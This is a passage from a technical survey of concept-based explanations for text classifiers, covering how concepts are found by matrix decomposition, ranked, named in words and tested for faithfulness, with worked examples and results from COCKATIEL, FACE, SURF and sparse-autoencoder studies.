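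Their other objection also applies to linear heads: it is unclear what removing a concept should mean. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, remove a concept from a language model by moving to the nearest activation whose dot product with the concept direction is zero. For praise in the third review, this gives

(2, 2, 2) − 1.2 · (2, 1, 0) = (−0.4, 0.8, 2)

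The label score falls by 2.4. Setting the NMF score to zero leaves (0, 1, 2), and the label score falls by 2. The results differ because the two themes overlap, so the method Li and colleagues used also removes part of the complaint. If the directions were at right angles, both kinds of removal would lower the label score by the same amount.

Li and colleagues also tested how consistent several measures of a concept's effect were. They excluded one that combined a tiny push along the concept direction with the change in the model's training loss, because it wasn't consistent enough.

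Jourdan and colleagues replace concept scores with zero, but their definition of the masks allows other values. With PCA and ICA, a score of zero means an average amount of the concept, so occlusion measures how the text differs from an average one.

With NMF, replacing a concept's score with its average instead of zero changes the explanation in the same way. Both concepts have an average score of 2/3 across the three reviews. Replacing the complaint-only review's praise score of 0 with 2/3 raises its label score by 1.33, so the explanation now shows that the lack of praise lowers the label score. With zero as the replacement, praise had no importance for this review.

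*Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) includes a deletion test that replaces concept values with zeros, equal values for all concepts, or the average from the training data. The same check is easy to run on a text classifier. If the ranking changes with the replacement, researchers should explain why they chose the one they used.

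## Describing concepts in words, and a complete method for reviews

A ranking might show that concept 7 of 20 has the largest effect on the "positive" label, but this means little to a reader who doesn't know what concept 7 is. A decomposition gives each concept only a direction, which is a list of several hundred numbers, and a score for each text. To describe a concept, someone has to look at inputs that raise its score and work out what they share.

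### Single words

In *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues run each reasonably common word in the dataset through the encoder as if it were a whole text, compute its concept scores, and describe each concept by its five highest-scoring words. If the decomposition allows negative scores, they also list the five lowest-scoring words, to show both ends of an SVD concept. The method takes little computation and requires no second model.

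One of their examples uses NMF with 20 concepts to explain a T5 model that predicts one of ten occupations from a biography. It includes these concepts:

| Highest-scoring words | Occupation the concept supports |
|---|---|
| dentistry, dentist, dental, tooth, teeth | Dentist |
| patel, bangalore, delhi, nagar, india | Dentist |
| faith, elizabeth, henry, kelly, london | Teacher |
| resolution, perception, globalization, welcome, impaction | Professor |

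The first list is easy to name. The second is more useful, because it suggests that Indian names and places make the classifier more likely to predict "dentist", which a developer would probably want to know. The last list has no clear meaning.

The main weakness is that the classifier learned from whole texts, so its activation for a single word may not reflect what that word does in a sentence. For example, "superb" on its own might score highly on a concept that, in real reviews, responds only to praise for actors. A word list also can't show a concept that depends on phrasing, such as faint praise ("not as bad as I expected").

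### Example texts

Showing the highest-scoring texts or excerpts avoids this problem, since these are real inputs. But Bolukbasi and colleagues found that, with BERT, the top texts for a random direction also tend to look coherent. They attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours that resemble one another. When annotators found a pattern in a set of ten sentences, it covered an average of 6.8 sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions, compared with 5.1 for randomly chosen sentences.

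The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the BERT study gives no confidence intervals, which matters because the annotators looked at only 25 neurons and 33 random directions. A simple precaution is to mix random directions in with the concepts and have people name them all without knowing which are which.

The highest-scoring texts for a concept can also be atypical. *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025) raises this problem for concepts in models that generate music, and uses the ten highest-scoring examples. This makes the description less dependent on a single odd example, but all ten still have extreme scores. Suppose the ten highest-scoring sentences for a film-review concept all praise the lead actors, while hundreds of sentences with medium scores only mention someone by name. The top ten would suggest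 "praise for the acting", even though the score usually reflects something else.

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) study a classifier that detects AI-written text, and they sample documents from the whole range of scores instead. For each concept, they sort documents into bins by score, with a separate bin for documents where the concept is inactive, and pick ten documents across the bins. They cut each document to a short passage around its highest-scoring word and mark the words where the concept is active. They then give a language model the passages, grouped by bin, and it writes a description of at most 20 words.

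### Highlighted words

Jourdan and colleagues use occlusion to find which words in a top-scoring sentence raised its concept score. They mask words, as in ordinary highlighting, but measure the drop in the concept score instead of the label score.

Occlusion can miss repeated evidence. In "a superb cast and wonderful performances", removing either "superb" or "wonderful" may barely lower the praise score, because the other word remains. The remaining text may also be ungrammatical and unlike anything in the training data. Masking whole clauses reduces both problems but gives a coarser result. Even an accurate highlight shows only where the score came from in one text, so a person still has to decide what the highlighted words have in common across texts.

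### Prepared lists of labels

*ConSim* also tests a way to name concepts automatically. Poché and colleagues ask OpenAI's o1 model to propose labels that might be relevant to the task, with sentences illustrating each one. They then give each discovered concept the label whose sentences have the highest average score on that concept.

This method always returns a label, even when nothing on the list fits. It also can't reveal anything the list's author didn't think of. A language model asked to suggest concepts for classifying biographies would probably include "dental care" but not "Indian names and places". The second concept in the table might therefore also be called "dental care", which would hide its most interesting feature. Reporting the gap between the top two labels' scores would at least expose the weak matches.

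### Labels written by a language model

A language model can also write a label directly from the examples, without a fixed list to choose from. This is the most popular method in research on the internals of language models, but it can produce vague labels. In a demonstration of the Interpreto library, Poché and colleagues applied semi-NMF to activations from a small language model reading news articles, and GPT-4.1-nano labelled the concepts. The first ten labels include "Entity Names", "Entity References", "Named Entity Indicators" and "Proper Nouns or Named Entities". Poché and colleagues warn that the labels depend heavily on the prompt, and can be too general to tell concepts apart or too specific to be useful.

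Labels that sound precise can still be wrong. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They took 300 from the best-scoring 0.6% of labels and measured two things:

- Precision: of the words and phrases that fitted the label, 64% activated the neuron.
- Recall: of the words and phrases that activated the neuron, 50% fitted the label.

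For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and it also responded in a sentence about Philadelphia.

These labels had looked good because the original score used only ten texts per neuron, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if one of the five random texts contains "2001", which is unlikely. Across the 300 labels, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with the new measure, so within this top group a higher original score did not indicate a better label.

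Huang and colleagues also swapped neuron values between prompts to see whether the model's output changed as the label implied, and found little or no effect. These results are for single neurons, and labels for directions from a decomposition may well be more accurate. But a poor label can get a high score for any direction, for the same reasons.

A label can also describe the inputs accurately but miss what the concept does. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) gives an example from a language model. Other models described a topic when they labelled a feature from its top texts, but a structure that could apply to any topic when they labelled it from text generated while the feature was amplified. This is only one feature, and most classifiers don't generate text. The closest equivalent for a classifier is to state, next to the concept's name, which class it supports.

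### Names given by people

People's expectations can affect how they name a concept. Participants in the ACE study on images often disagreed about what to call a concept, even when they could easily see that its examples belonged together. Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge that the names in COCKATIEL depend on who is looking, and suggest using topic models to find a common theme more objectively. Someone who knows that a concept comes from positive reviews will probably look for praise, so two people could name the concepts separately, without seeing the predicted class or the importance scores.

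Everyday language is also ambiguous. Huang and colleagues note that "years between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2000 and 2003. Similarly, "praise for the acting" might or might not cover praise for the casting, or a remark that the lead deserved a better script. A person can settle this by writing a few borderline examples alongside the concept's name.

### Testing a name

*Semantic Regexes* (2025) separates generation tests from discrimination tests. In a generation test, a language model writes new texts that fit the description, and the researcher checks whether they raise the concept score. A description that is too broad fails because many of the new texts have nothing to do with the concept. In a discrimination test, a language model decides whether the description fits texts already known to have high scores. A description that is too narrow fails because it misses many of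 them.

For example, if a concept responds to praise for any actor but to no other praise, the description "praise" is too broad and would fail a generation test. "Praise for the lead actress" is too narrow, but it would pass that test and fail only a discrimination test. Shafran and colleagues used a generation test, running their semi-NMF concepts on sentences written to fit each description, so descriptions that were too narrow could still have passed.

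Dugan and colleagues test descriptions across the whole range of scores. A language model reads a description and 50 documents and predicts which bin each document came from. The description's score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true bins. They keep only concepts whose descriptions score above 0.7 and train a simple linear classifier on those.

Discarding the other concepts lowered the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) only slightly, from 97.5 to 96.8 on texts similar to the training data. The original neural detector scored 98.0. This suggests that well-described concepts contain most of the information needed for the task. It doesn't show that the original detector relied on them, because the linear classifier is a new model. If the goal is to explain an existing classifier, dropping an important concept because nobody can describe it would hide part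 of what the classifier does. It would be better to keep the concept in the ranking and mark it as unnamed.

### COCKATIEL from start to finish

COCKATIEL combines the three steps of finding, ranking and describing concepts. For film reviews, Jourdan and colleagues used a RoBERTa classifier trained on IMDB, with the ReLU that NMF needs in its head. To explain the label "positive", the procedure is:

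1. Collect the reviews that the classifier labels positive, split them into sentences, and compute an activation for each sentence.
2. Factorize the resulting matrix with NMF into 20 concepts.
3. Rank the concepts by their total Sobol indices for the "positive" label score.
4. Take some sentences, mask each word or clause in turn, and record how much each concept's score falls.
5. Colour the words by the concept they affect most, with darker colours for larger effects, and choose a name for each important concept.

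The same steps, applied to the reviews that the classifier labels negative, give a separate set of concepts for that class.

The first step uses predicted labels, not true ones, because the aim is to explain the classifier's behaviour. The sentences therefore also come from reviews that the classifier got wrong. A concept for the positive class need not be positive itself, since a favourable review can contain a sentence about a weak script.

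On IMDB, three concepts accounted for most of the importance in each class. Jourdan and colleagues named the positive ones "the favorite movie", "technically good/interesting movie" and "good comedy or family movie", and the negative ones "the worst movie", "middling movie" and "boring movie". "The worst movie" adds little to the label "negative", but "middling movie" suggests that the classifier treats lukewarm remarks as signs of a negative review. A reader could test this by running the classifier on a few lukewarm sentences.

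They also explained an LSTM, a simpler network, and found only one important concept per class: positive language and negative language. They see this as confirmation that a simpler model uses simpler concepts. This may be true, but they extracted only five concepts from the LSTM and 20 from RoBERTa, which could explain part of the difference. Extracting the same number from both models would show whether it does.

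### How the highlighting is calculated

For concept k and word j in text x, the effect of the word is

φ = uₖ(x) − uₖ(x without word j)

where uₖ is the concept score. In the paper's formula, the score comes from fitting the activation a with that concept alone:

uₖ = max(0, a · wₖ / ‖wₖ‖²)

This is simpler than fitting all the concepts together, as the factorization does, but it can mix up concepts whose directions overlap. Take the sentence "the script drags, but the two leads are superb", and suppose that it has the activation (2, 2, 2), with the directions (2, 1, 0) for praise and (0, 1, 2) for complaint. Suppose also that masking "superb" changes the activation to (0.4, 1.2, 2), which is 0.2 times the praise direction plus the whole complaint direction. The two ways of scoring then give:

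| Concept and method | Score before | Score after | Effect of "superb" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise, fitted together | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Complaint, fitted together | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Praise, fitted alone | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Complaint, fitted alone | 1.2 | 1.04 | 0.16 |

When each concept is fitted alone, "superb" appears to contribute a little to the complaint. The error is small here, but it grows as the directions become more similar.

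The colours can also depend on the arbitrary scale of each NMF concept. Each word takes the colour of the concept it affects most, which is found by comparing scores across concepts, so some words could change colour between equivalent factorizations. Rescaling every concept direction to length 1 before the comparison would fix this.

### The deletion and insertion curves on IMDB

To check the ranking, Jourdan and colleagues ran the deletion and insertion tests with the Sobol order, a random order and the reversed Sobol order. On both tests, the Sobol order was better than the random one and much better than the reversed one. They plot the results as curves but don't give the areas under them, so it's hard to say how large the advantage was.

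Jourdan et al. repeated the tests on ten sets of 10,000 reviews and calculated the mean and standard deviation. IMDB has only 50,000 reviews, so the sets must overlap, and the variation between them probably understates the uncertainty. That variation also doesn't include differences between training runs, since they report only one run for each model.

The comparison shows that the Sobol indices contain some information about which concepts the head uses, but ranking by exact contribution would have been a more demanding baseline. The curves also do not depend on the concepts' names, so they would be identical if "boring movie" were renamed "good comedy".

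### The beer-review test

To test whether the concepts match ones people use, Jourdan and colleagues took 994 beer reviews in which annotators had marked the passages about appearance, aroma, palate (how the beer feels in the mouth) and taste. The classifier learned only to predict whether the overall rating was positive, so any concept that picks out these passages was found without labels for the individual aspects.

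Precision is now the share of the text selected by a concept that annotators also marked, and recall is the share of the annotated text that the concept selects. The best rival was ConRAT, which builds concepts into the classifier and also learns only from the overall rating. The results in the rows marked l = 20 are:

| Aspect | COCKATIEL precision | COCKATIEL recall | COCKATIEL F1 | ConRAT precision | ConRAT recall | ConRAT F1 |
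|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 67.5 | 71.4 | 69.4 | 57.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 |
| Aroma | 34.1 | 42.3 | 37.7 | 31.9 | 35.5 | 33.6 |
| Palate | 24.8 | 46.7 | 32.4 | 29.0 | 36.3 | 32.3 |
| Taste | 36.1 | 73.3 | 48.4 | 56.5 | 33.9 | 42.4 |
| Average | 40.6 | 58.4 | 47.0 | 43.8 | 39.7 | 40.9 |

The paper states that COCKATIEL did better on precision, recall and F1, but its average precision was lower than ConRAT's. COCKATIEL's advantage comes from recall, and most of the gain in F1 comes from appearance. For palate, the two methods are nearly tied.

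### What l means

The label l = 20 means different things for the two methods. For COCKATIEL, it is the number of concepts. In *Rationalization through Concepts*, which introduced ConRAT, Antognini and Faltings (2021) use ℓ for the number of consecutive words that each concept selects, which COCKATIEL does not limit. For their main comparison on beer reviews, they trained ConRAT with ten concepts at both lengths and kept the five that overlapped least.

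A fixed selection length limits recall. Recall divided by precision equals the amount of selected text divided by the amount of annotated text. For ConRAT on taste, this ratio is 33.9/56.5, or 60%, so a 20-word selection is only about 60% as long as the average passage about taste, which must be around 33 words. Even if ConRAT placed every selection perfectly, its recall could not be much higher than 60%, while COCKATIEL's was 73.3%. COCKATIEL's ratio for taste is about 2, so it selected about twice as much text as the annotators did.

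The rows marked l = 10 are even less comparable. COCKATIEL's average F1 is 45.5 with ten concepts, close to its result with 20, whereas ConRAT's falls from 40.9 to 23.8 because each selection is now only ten words long. With so few words, ConRAT's recall on taste can't be much higher than 29%. As a crude baseline, selecting every word of the beer reviews (184 on average) would give a precision of about 18% on taste, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 31. ConRAT's F1 with ten-word selections is lower, at 20.3. COCKATIEL's F1 with 20 concepts is 48.4, well above the baseline, so its result is not just an effect of selecting a lot of text.

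### How the concepts were chosen

For each aspect, Jourdan and colleagues chose the concept with the highest F1 on the annotated reviews and reported that same F1, which makes the result somewhat too favourable. The bias is probably modest, since there were few concepts to choose from and halving their number lowered the average F1 by only 1.5 points. Choosing the concepts on half of the reviews and testing them on the other half would remove the bias.

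ConRAT also had human help, as Antognini and Faltings matched its five remaining concepts to the aspects by hand, though they did not search for the highest F1. They report an average F1 of 44.9 for ConRAT over five aspects, including the overall impression, on which it did best with 60.7. The COCKATIEL paper leaves this aspect out for every method, which lowers ConRAT's average to 40.9. COCKATIEL also explains a pretrained RoBERTa model, while ConRAT uses a smaller recurrent network, so some of the gap may come from better activations rather than the method of finding concepts.

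A more serious limitation, which Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge, is that the search did not account for the concepts' importance. The concept that best matches "appearance" might have a Sobol index close to zero. The test shows that NMF can find directions in the activations that correspond to familiar aspects of beer, but not that the classifier uses those aspects to predict the rating. Restricting the search to the concepts with the highest Sobol indices would test the explanation better. Repeating the search with 20 random directions would also show how much of the match comes from NMF.

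The test also doesn't evaluate how a person would name the concepts, because the names come from the annotations. Antognini and Faltings came closer to testing this in a separate experiment with ConRAT. Participants saw only the words that a concept had selected and had to guess both the aspect and whether the opinion was positive or negative. A random guess had a 10% chance of being right. ConRAT had the highest success rate of the five methods they compared. The same experiment would work for the words that COCKATIEL highlights.

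## Whether the concepts are true to the model

A concept can have a clear name and a high rank and still misdescribe the classifier. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against confusing an explanation's faithfulness to the model with its plausibility to people. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. They suggest that the worst case could be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, because the judge may then rely on reasoning that the model never used.

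They also set rules for testing faithfulness. People shouldn't judge it, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matches the model wouldn't need the explanation. The test shouldn't use correct answers either, since an explanation has to account for the model's mistakes. By these rules, the beer-review test in COCKATIEL measures plausibility, because it compares concepts with passages that annotators marked.

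An explanation can also be useful without being true to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system, because they would know to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible. But they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the model reached its answer.

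Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail on some inputs. They recommend measuring how faithful a method is for a given task or group of inputs, instead of declaring it faithful or unfaithful.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

For a matrix decomposition, "the concepts are true to the model" can mean any of these:

1. The concepts rebuild the activations, so U Wᵀ is close to A.
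2. The concepts preserve the outputs, so the head gives nearly the same outputs on the rebuilt activations as on the original ones. This is fidelity.
3. The model uses the concepts as described. For example, praise for the acting really does raise the "positive" score by the stated amount.

None of these claims implies the next. In the three-review example, keeping only SVD's first direction preserves 82% of the squared size of the activations. But with head weights of (1, 0, −1), it changes the outputs from 2, −2 and 0 to 0 for all three reviews.

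Preserving the outputs doesn't show that the model uses the concepts either. For example, the earlier head, which computes min(1, acting + photography) + 0.3 · music, outputs 1 for a review that praises only the acting. If a decomposition rebuilt that review as one that praises only the photography, the output would still be 1, so fidelity would be perfect but the explanation would be wrong.

The same gap exists with a linear head. Both exact factorizations of the review (4, 3, 2) preserve the head's output perfectly, but only one includes a concept that counts against the review.

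Anyone who treats fidelity as proof of faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption in much of the literature, and these examples violate it.

### Measuring the fit

Let a be a text's activation and â the rebuilt one, and let p and q be the label probabilities that the head gives for them. The usual measures are:

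- Relative error: ‖A − U Wᵀ‖ / ‖A‖
- Label agreement: the share of texts for which g(a) and g(â) have the same highest-scoring label
- Output error: the square root of the average of (g(a) − g(â))²
- KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence: KL(p‖q) = Σ p_c ln(p_c / q_c), summed over the labels c

The relative error concerns only the activations, while the other three measure fidelity. The results below are for three decompositions of the reviews, each with a single concept. For the probabilities, the head's output is the score for "positive" minus the score for "negative".

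| Direction kept | Squared size kept | Relative error | Outputs (originally 2, −2, 0) | Output error | Average KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 82% | 0.43 | 0, 0, 0 | 1.63 | 0.22 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 56% | 0.66 | 2, 0.4, 2.4 | 1.96 | 0.36 |
| (1, 0, −1) | 18% | 0.90 | 2, −2, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The direction that fits the activations worst is the only one that preserves the outputs, so a close fit is neither necessary nor sufficient for fidelity.

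Label agreement is the easiest measure to understand, but it ignores confidence. If the probability of "positive" falls from 99% to 51%, the labels still agree. Agreement can also be high for trivial reasons. If a spam filter labels 95% of messages "not spam", a decomposition that makes it label every message "not spam" has 95% agreement.

KL divergence reflects changes in confidence, but it has no natural scale. Kumar and Ahuja consider it useful for comparing methods but hard to interpret on its own. They prefer half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ Σ |p_c − q_c|, which is the share of probability that moves from one label to another. With the direction (1, 1, 1), this is 0.38 for the praise-only review, whose probability of "positive" falls from 88% to 50%.

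### Why only some errors change the output

A first-order expansion shows which reconstruction errors matter:

g(â) − g(a) ≈ ∇g(a) · (â − a)

The change in the output is approximately the dot product of the head's gradient with the error. Any part of the error at right angles to the gradient has no effect, to first order. With a linear head, the gradient is the weight vector r and the formula is exact.

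For the praise-only review, SVD's first direction gives an error of (1, 1, 1) − (2, 1, 0) = (−1, 0, 1). Its dot product with (1, 0, −1) is −2, so the output falls from 2 to 0. An error of (1, 0, 1) would leave the output at 2. SVD, NMF and k-means all minimise the squared error, which is the same for both errors.

With more than two labels, each label score has its own gradient, so more directions matter. If the head is nonlinear, the formula is reliable only for small errors, but a decomposition with only a few concepts can leave large errors.

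The size of the error still sets a limit on the damage. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove that

output error ≤ L · reconstruction error

where both errors are root mean squares over the texts and L is the most that the head can amplify a change in the activation. For a single linear output, L is the length of r. In the example, the reconstruction error is √(4/3) ≈ 1.15 and L is √2 ≈ 1.41, so the limit is 1.63. This is exactly the output error in the table, because the whole error lies along the head's weights. The example is therefore as bad as a reconstruction error of that size can be.

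Real classifiers seem to have less output error than the theorem's limit allows. Kůr and colleagues tested PCA, NMF, k-means and two kinds of autoencoder on a ResNet-50 image classifier, with 5, 25 and 50 concepts. Just before the final layer, the output error was about a quarter of the limit, almost regardless of the method or the number of concepts. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that had little effect on the head's output. The theorem also applies to text classifiers, but the quarter figure comes from one image model and might be different for BERT.

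Their analysis also clarifies what a concept's contribution explains. With a linear head, the contributions and the constant b add up to the output for the rebuilt activation, which can differ from the classifier's real output. One could show readers the difference as a separate item:

g(a) = b + u₁(w₁ · r) + u₂(w₂ · r) + … + r · (a − â)

The last term is the part of the label score that no concept explains. If it is larger than most of the contributions, the ranking does not explain that prediction well.

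### Completeness

Fidelity measures send the rebuilt activation through the original head. Completeness measures instead ask whether the concept scores contain enough information to recover the label in some way. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, define it as

completeness = (best accuracy from the concept scores − chance) / (model's accuracy − chance)

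To estimate the best accuracy possible from the concept scores, they train a small network with 500 hidden units to turn the scores back into an activation, which the original head then classifies. A value of 0 means classifying from the scores is no better than guessing, and 1 means it is as accurate as the model.

They show why it helps to score concepts together. Suppose a label depends on whether an odd number of features is present, and each feature is present half the time. Someone who knows all but one of the features can still only guess the label, so completeness is 0. Adding the missing feature raises it to 1. A method that scores concepts one at a time could miss that the features together determine the label.

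Yeh and colleagues also trained a convolutional network that classified IMDB reviews with 90% accuracy, then learned four concepts from passages of ten consecutive words. Unlike SVD or NMF, their method chooses concepts that help to predict the label. Common words included "worst" and "awful" for one concept, "not" and "too" for another, "movies" and "like" for a third, and "excellent" and "wonderful" for the fourth. Together, the four concepts had a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%.

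When a classifier has only two labels, a single concept for overall sentiment could reach the same completeness, so a high value doesn't show that four concepts describe the classifier in useful detail.

The definition also compares predictions with the true labels, contrary to Jacovi and Goldberg's advice. Two classifiers that are both 90% accurate can disagree on as many as 20% of reviews, so a completeness of 1 doesn't guarantee agreement with the model. Kůr and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how well the concept scores can recover the model's own outputs.

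The learned network can also compute things that the original head doesn't. The direction (2, 1, 0) in the table represents praise, and the three reviews have scores of 1, 0.2 and 1.2 on it. Because these scores are all different, a flexible function could map them to the correct outputs of 2, −2 and 0. The concept would then be complete for these reviews, although the original head gives 2, 0.4 and 2.4 on the rebuilt activations. This is easy with only three reviews, but a large network can find similar shortcuts in real data. On ResNet-50, at least, Kůr and colleagues found that replacing the original head with a trained one reduced the error by at most about 9%.

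### FACE: adding the outputs to NMF

If fidelity matters, one can include it in the search for concepts. *FACE*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, does this by adding a KL term to NMF:

minimise ½‖A − U Wᵀ‖² + λ · KL(p‖q) subject to U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

The number λ sets how much the outputs count. Multiplicative updates no longer work because the KL term depends on the head, so the algorithm takes gradient steps and sets any negative entries to zero.

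The experiments compare this with two NMF methods that ignore the head: CRAFT and ICE, the method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020. All the test images were ones that the classifier labelled correctly. After rebuilding the activations with CRAFT, the classifier recognised only 40% of the images of trains. With the KL term, it still recognised every image in all the classes shown. These are the results for the ResNet-34 network with 25 concepts:

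| Images | Measure | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Squared error | 0.296 | 0.451 | 0.497 |
| ImageNet | KL divergence | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| COCO | Squared error | 0.308 | 0.457 | 0.462 |
| COCO | KL divergence | 0.596 | 0.600 | 0.458 |
| CelebA | Squared error | 0.148 | 0.498 | 0.375 |
| CelebA | KL divergence | 0.212 | 0.110 | 0.021 |

ICE has the smallest squared error on every dataset, but its KL divergence is always higher than FACE's. The pattern from the three-review example also appears in real networks.

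FACE's improvement over CRAFT is small on ImageNet, but on CelebA, which has only four classes here, the KL divergence falls by four fifths. By Pinsker's inequality, the share of probability that moves between labels is at most √(KL/2). For FACE, this limit is about 33% on ImageNet and 10% on CelebA, so the KL term is far from guaranteeing unchanged outputs.

FACE also did better than both competing methods on concept deletion and insertion. But a very large λ made the results worse on ImageNet and COCO, so λ needs tuning for each dataset.

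*FACE* makes two claims that go too far. It says that a small reconstruction error alone gives no guarantee about the predictions, but Kůr and colleagues prove that it does give one, although the guarantee is weak when the head's weights are large. It also concludes that the model actually relies on facial features for pictures labelled "gray hair", where FACE's top concept was facial features and CRAFT's was hair. A lower KL divergence shows that FACE's concepts preserve the outputs better as a set, but not what any single concept means or whether the model relies on it. Covering the hair and the face in turn would be a more direct test.

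All the experiments used images and convolutional networks, and the paper calls an extension to transformers non-trivial. But COCKATIEL's version of RoBERTa has both things the formula needs, non-negative activations and a linear head, so the experiment seems feasible.

With two labels, though, the probabilities depend on only one direction in the activations. The KL term would make the concepts add up correctly along that direction, and only the reconstruction error would constrain the others. Adding the term would probably improve fidelity easily, but it would not help much to separate praise for the acting from praise for the photography.

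### Testing the explanation that a reader sees

A reader sees concept scores and importance scores, not the rebuilt activations, and has to work out from these scores why the model chose its label. In their CVPR 2026 paper, Kumar and Ahuja argue that a test of faithfulness should use the same information. They call the rule that turns an explanation into a predicted output a surrogate, and object that earlier surrogates are too complicated for any reader to carry out.

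Their own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), uses a weighted sum. The predicted score for class c is

ŷ_c = α_c₁ u_c₁ + α_c₂ u_c₂ + …

where u_ck is the score of the class's concept k and α_ck is its importance. SURF then compares these predictions with the model's outputs for every class, using the average absolute difference in label scores and the share of probability that moves between labels.

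To check the measures themselves, Kumar and Ahuja built explanations whose quality they knew in advance. The perfect explanation uses the classifier's own weights as its concepts and importances. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the concepts as well. This table gives the share of probability that moved, where 0 means perfect faithfulness:

| Explanation | Rebuild, then original head | Learned network, then original head | Weighted sum (SURF) |
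|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Random importances | 0 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Random concepts and importances | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.88 |

Rebuilding the activation is still a sensible test of the decomposition alone, even though it ignores the importances. The learned network that Yeh and colleagues use to measure completeness gives a much better result for the random concepts than for the perfect ones. It has about a million adjustable weights and may learn each class's typical value on a random direction. It probably fails on the perfect explanation because of a training problem, since a network that solves the task should exist.

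The experiment also shows that label agreement can be a weak test of whether the concepts are true to the model. With random importances, the weighted sum still gave the same top label as the model for 97.5% of the images, even though most of the probability had moved to other classes.

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods, with five concepts for each of 101 kinds of object. Some of the results for ResNet-50 were:

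| Method | Label agreement | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|
| SVD (Graziani and colleagues) | 0.2% | 0.93 |
| NMF (CRAFT) | 90.6% | 0.88 |
| NMF (ICE) | 98.9% | 0.63 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.20 |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. This is fair for the explanations as a whole, but it is weaker evidence about the concepts themselves, because SURF treats each importance score as the effect of one unit of a concept, and many importance scores mean something else.

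The two NMF concepts for the three reviews have effects of 2 and −2 per unit. With these effects as importances, the weighted sum gives the correct outputs of 2, −2 and 0. With Sobol indices, which are 0.5 for both concepts, the same decomposition gives 0.5, 0.5 and 1. CRAFT ranks concepts by Sobol indices, so its poor result may have more to do with the indices than with NMF.

Kumar and Ahuja mention another reason for the poor results. Most of the methods find each class's concepts using only images of that class, but SURF uses those concepts to predict the class's score on every image. COCKATIEL also finds separate concepts for each class, so it would probably have the same problem with text. An activation matrix shared across classes would avoid this problem.

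The benchmark contains no text classifiers. One of its models is a vision transformer that estimates people's ages. Neither NMF method could be used on it because it has negative activations, as an unmodified BERT does. The SVD explanation differed from the model's own estimates by 32.6 years on average, and the sparse autoencoder's differed by 3.67 years. SURF is easy to compute for any text classifier with a linear head, but it doesn't apply to a head with hidden layers.

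### Label agreement and concept removal on text

The most direct evidence on text classifiers comes from Le Bail and colleagues. They measured label agreement, then removed one concept at a time and counted how often the label changed in texts where that concept was active. The averages for BERT on four datasets, with 20 concepts per method, were:

| Method | Label agreement | Labels changed by removing one concept |
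|---|---|---|
| ICA | 99.5% | 2.5% |
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 97.4% | 2.0% |
| ConceptSHAP (Yeh and colleagues) | 96.5% | 6.6% |
| ClassifSAE | 97.7% | 9.9% |
| HI-Concept | 99.3% | 29.7% |

HI-Concept trains its concepts to have a large effect on the predictions. HI-Concept and ICA preserve almost exactly the same share of labels, but removing one of HI-Concept's concepts has about twelve times the effect of removing one of ICA's. So we can't tell from label agreement alone how much each concept affects the predictions.

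The last column is not a ranking of faithfulness. ICA's concepts are active in every text, and each may contribute only a little. If the classifier does combine many weak signals, small effects are the correct result. Conversely, a single concept meaning "positive rather than negative" would do very well in both columns, since removing it could change about half of the labels in a balanced dataset.

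### When a fit to the outputs misleads

FACE, HI-Concept, ClassifSAE and the method from Yeh and colleagues all use labels or outputs to find concepts. One objection is that such methods can create concepts that produce the right output differently from how the model does.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model. They trained one sparse autoencoder to rebuild the activations at a middle layer, and another only to keep the model's output probabilities the same. For about the same loss in the language model's performance, the second autoencoder needed an average of 28 active concepts per token, compared with 69 for the first.

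But the objection was justified. With the output-trained autoencoder in place, the activations in later layers were much further from the original ones, so the model was computing similar outputs in a different way. Retraining with another random seed also gave quite different concepts. Many sets of concepts can apparently produce the same outputs, so the outputs alone don't determine which set is right.

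Braun and colleagues reduced the problem by also penalising errors in the later layers. This version needed 37 active concepts per token and reproduced later-layer activations about as accurately as the standard autoencoder. Its concepts were similar across seeds.

A text classifier that is split just before a linear head has no later layers to check. In this case, the reconstruction term in FACE serves a similar purpose to that check, because it discourages rebuilt activations that produce the right output but are very different from the originals. A method trained only on the outputs would lack this protection.

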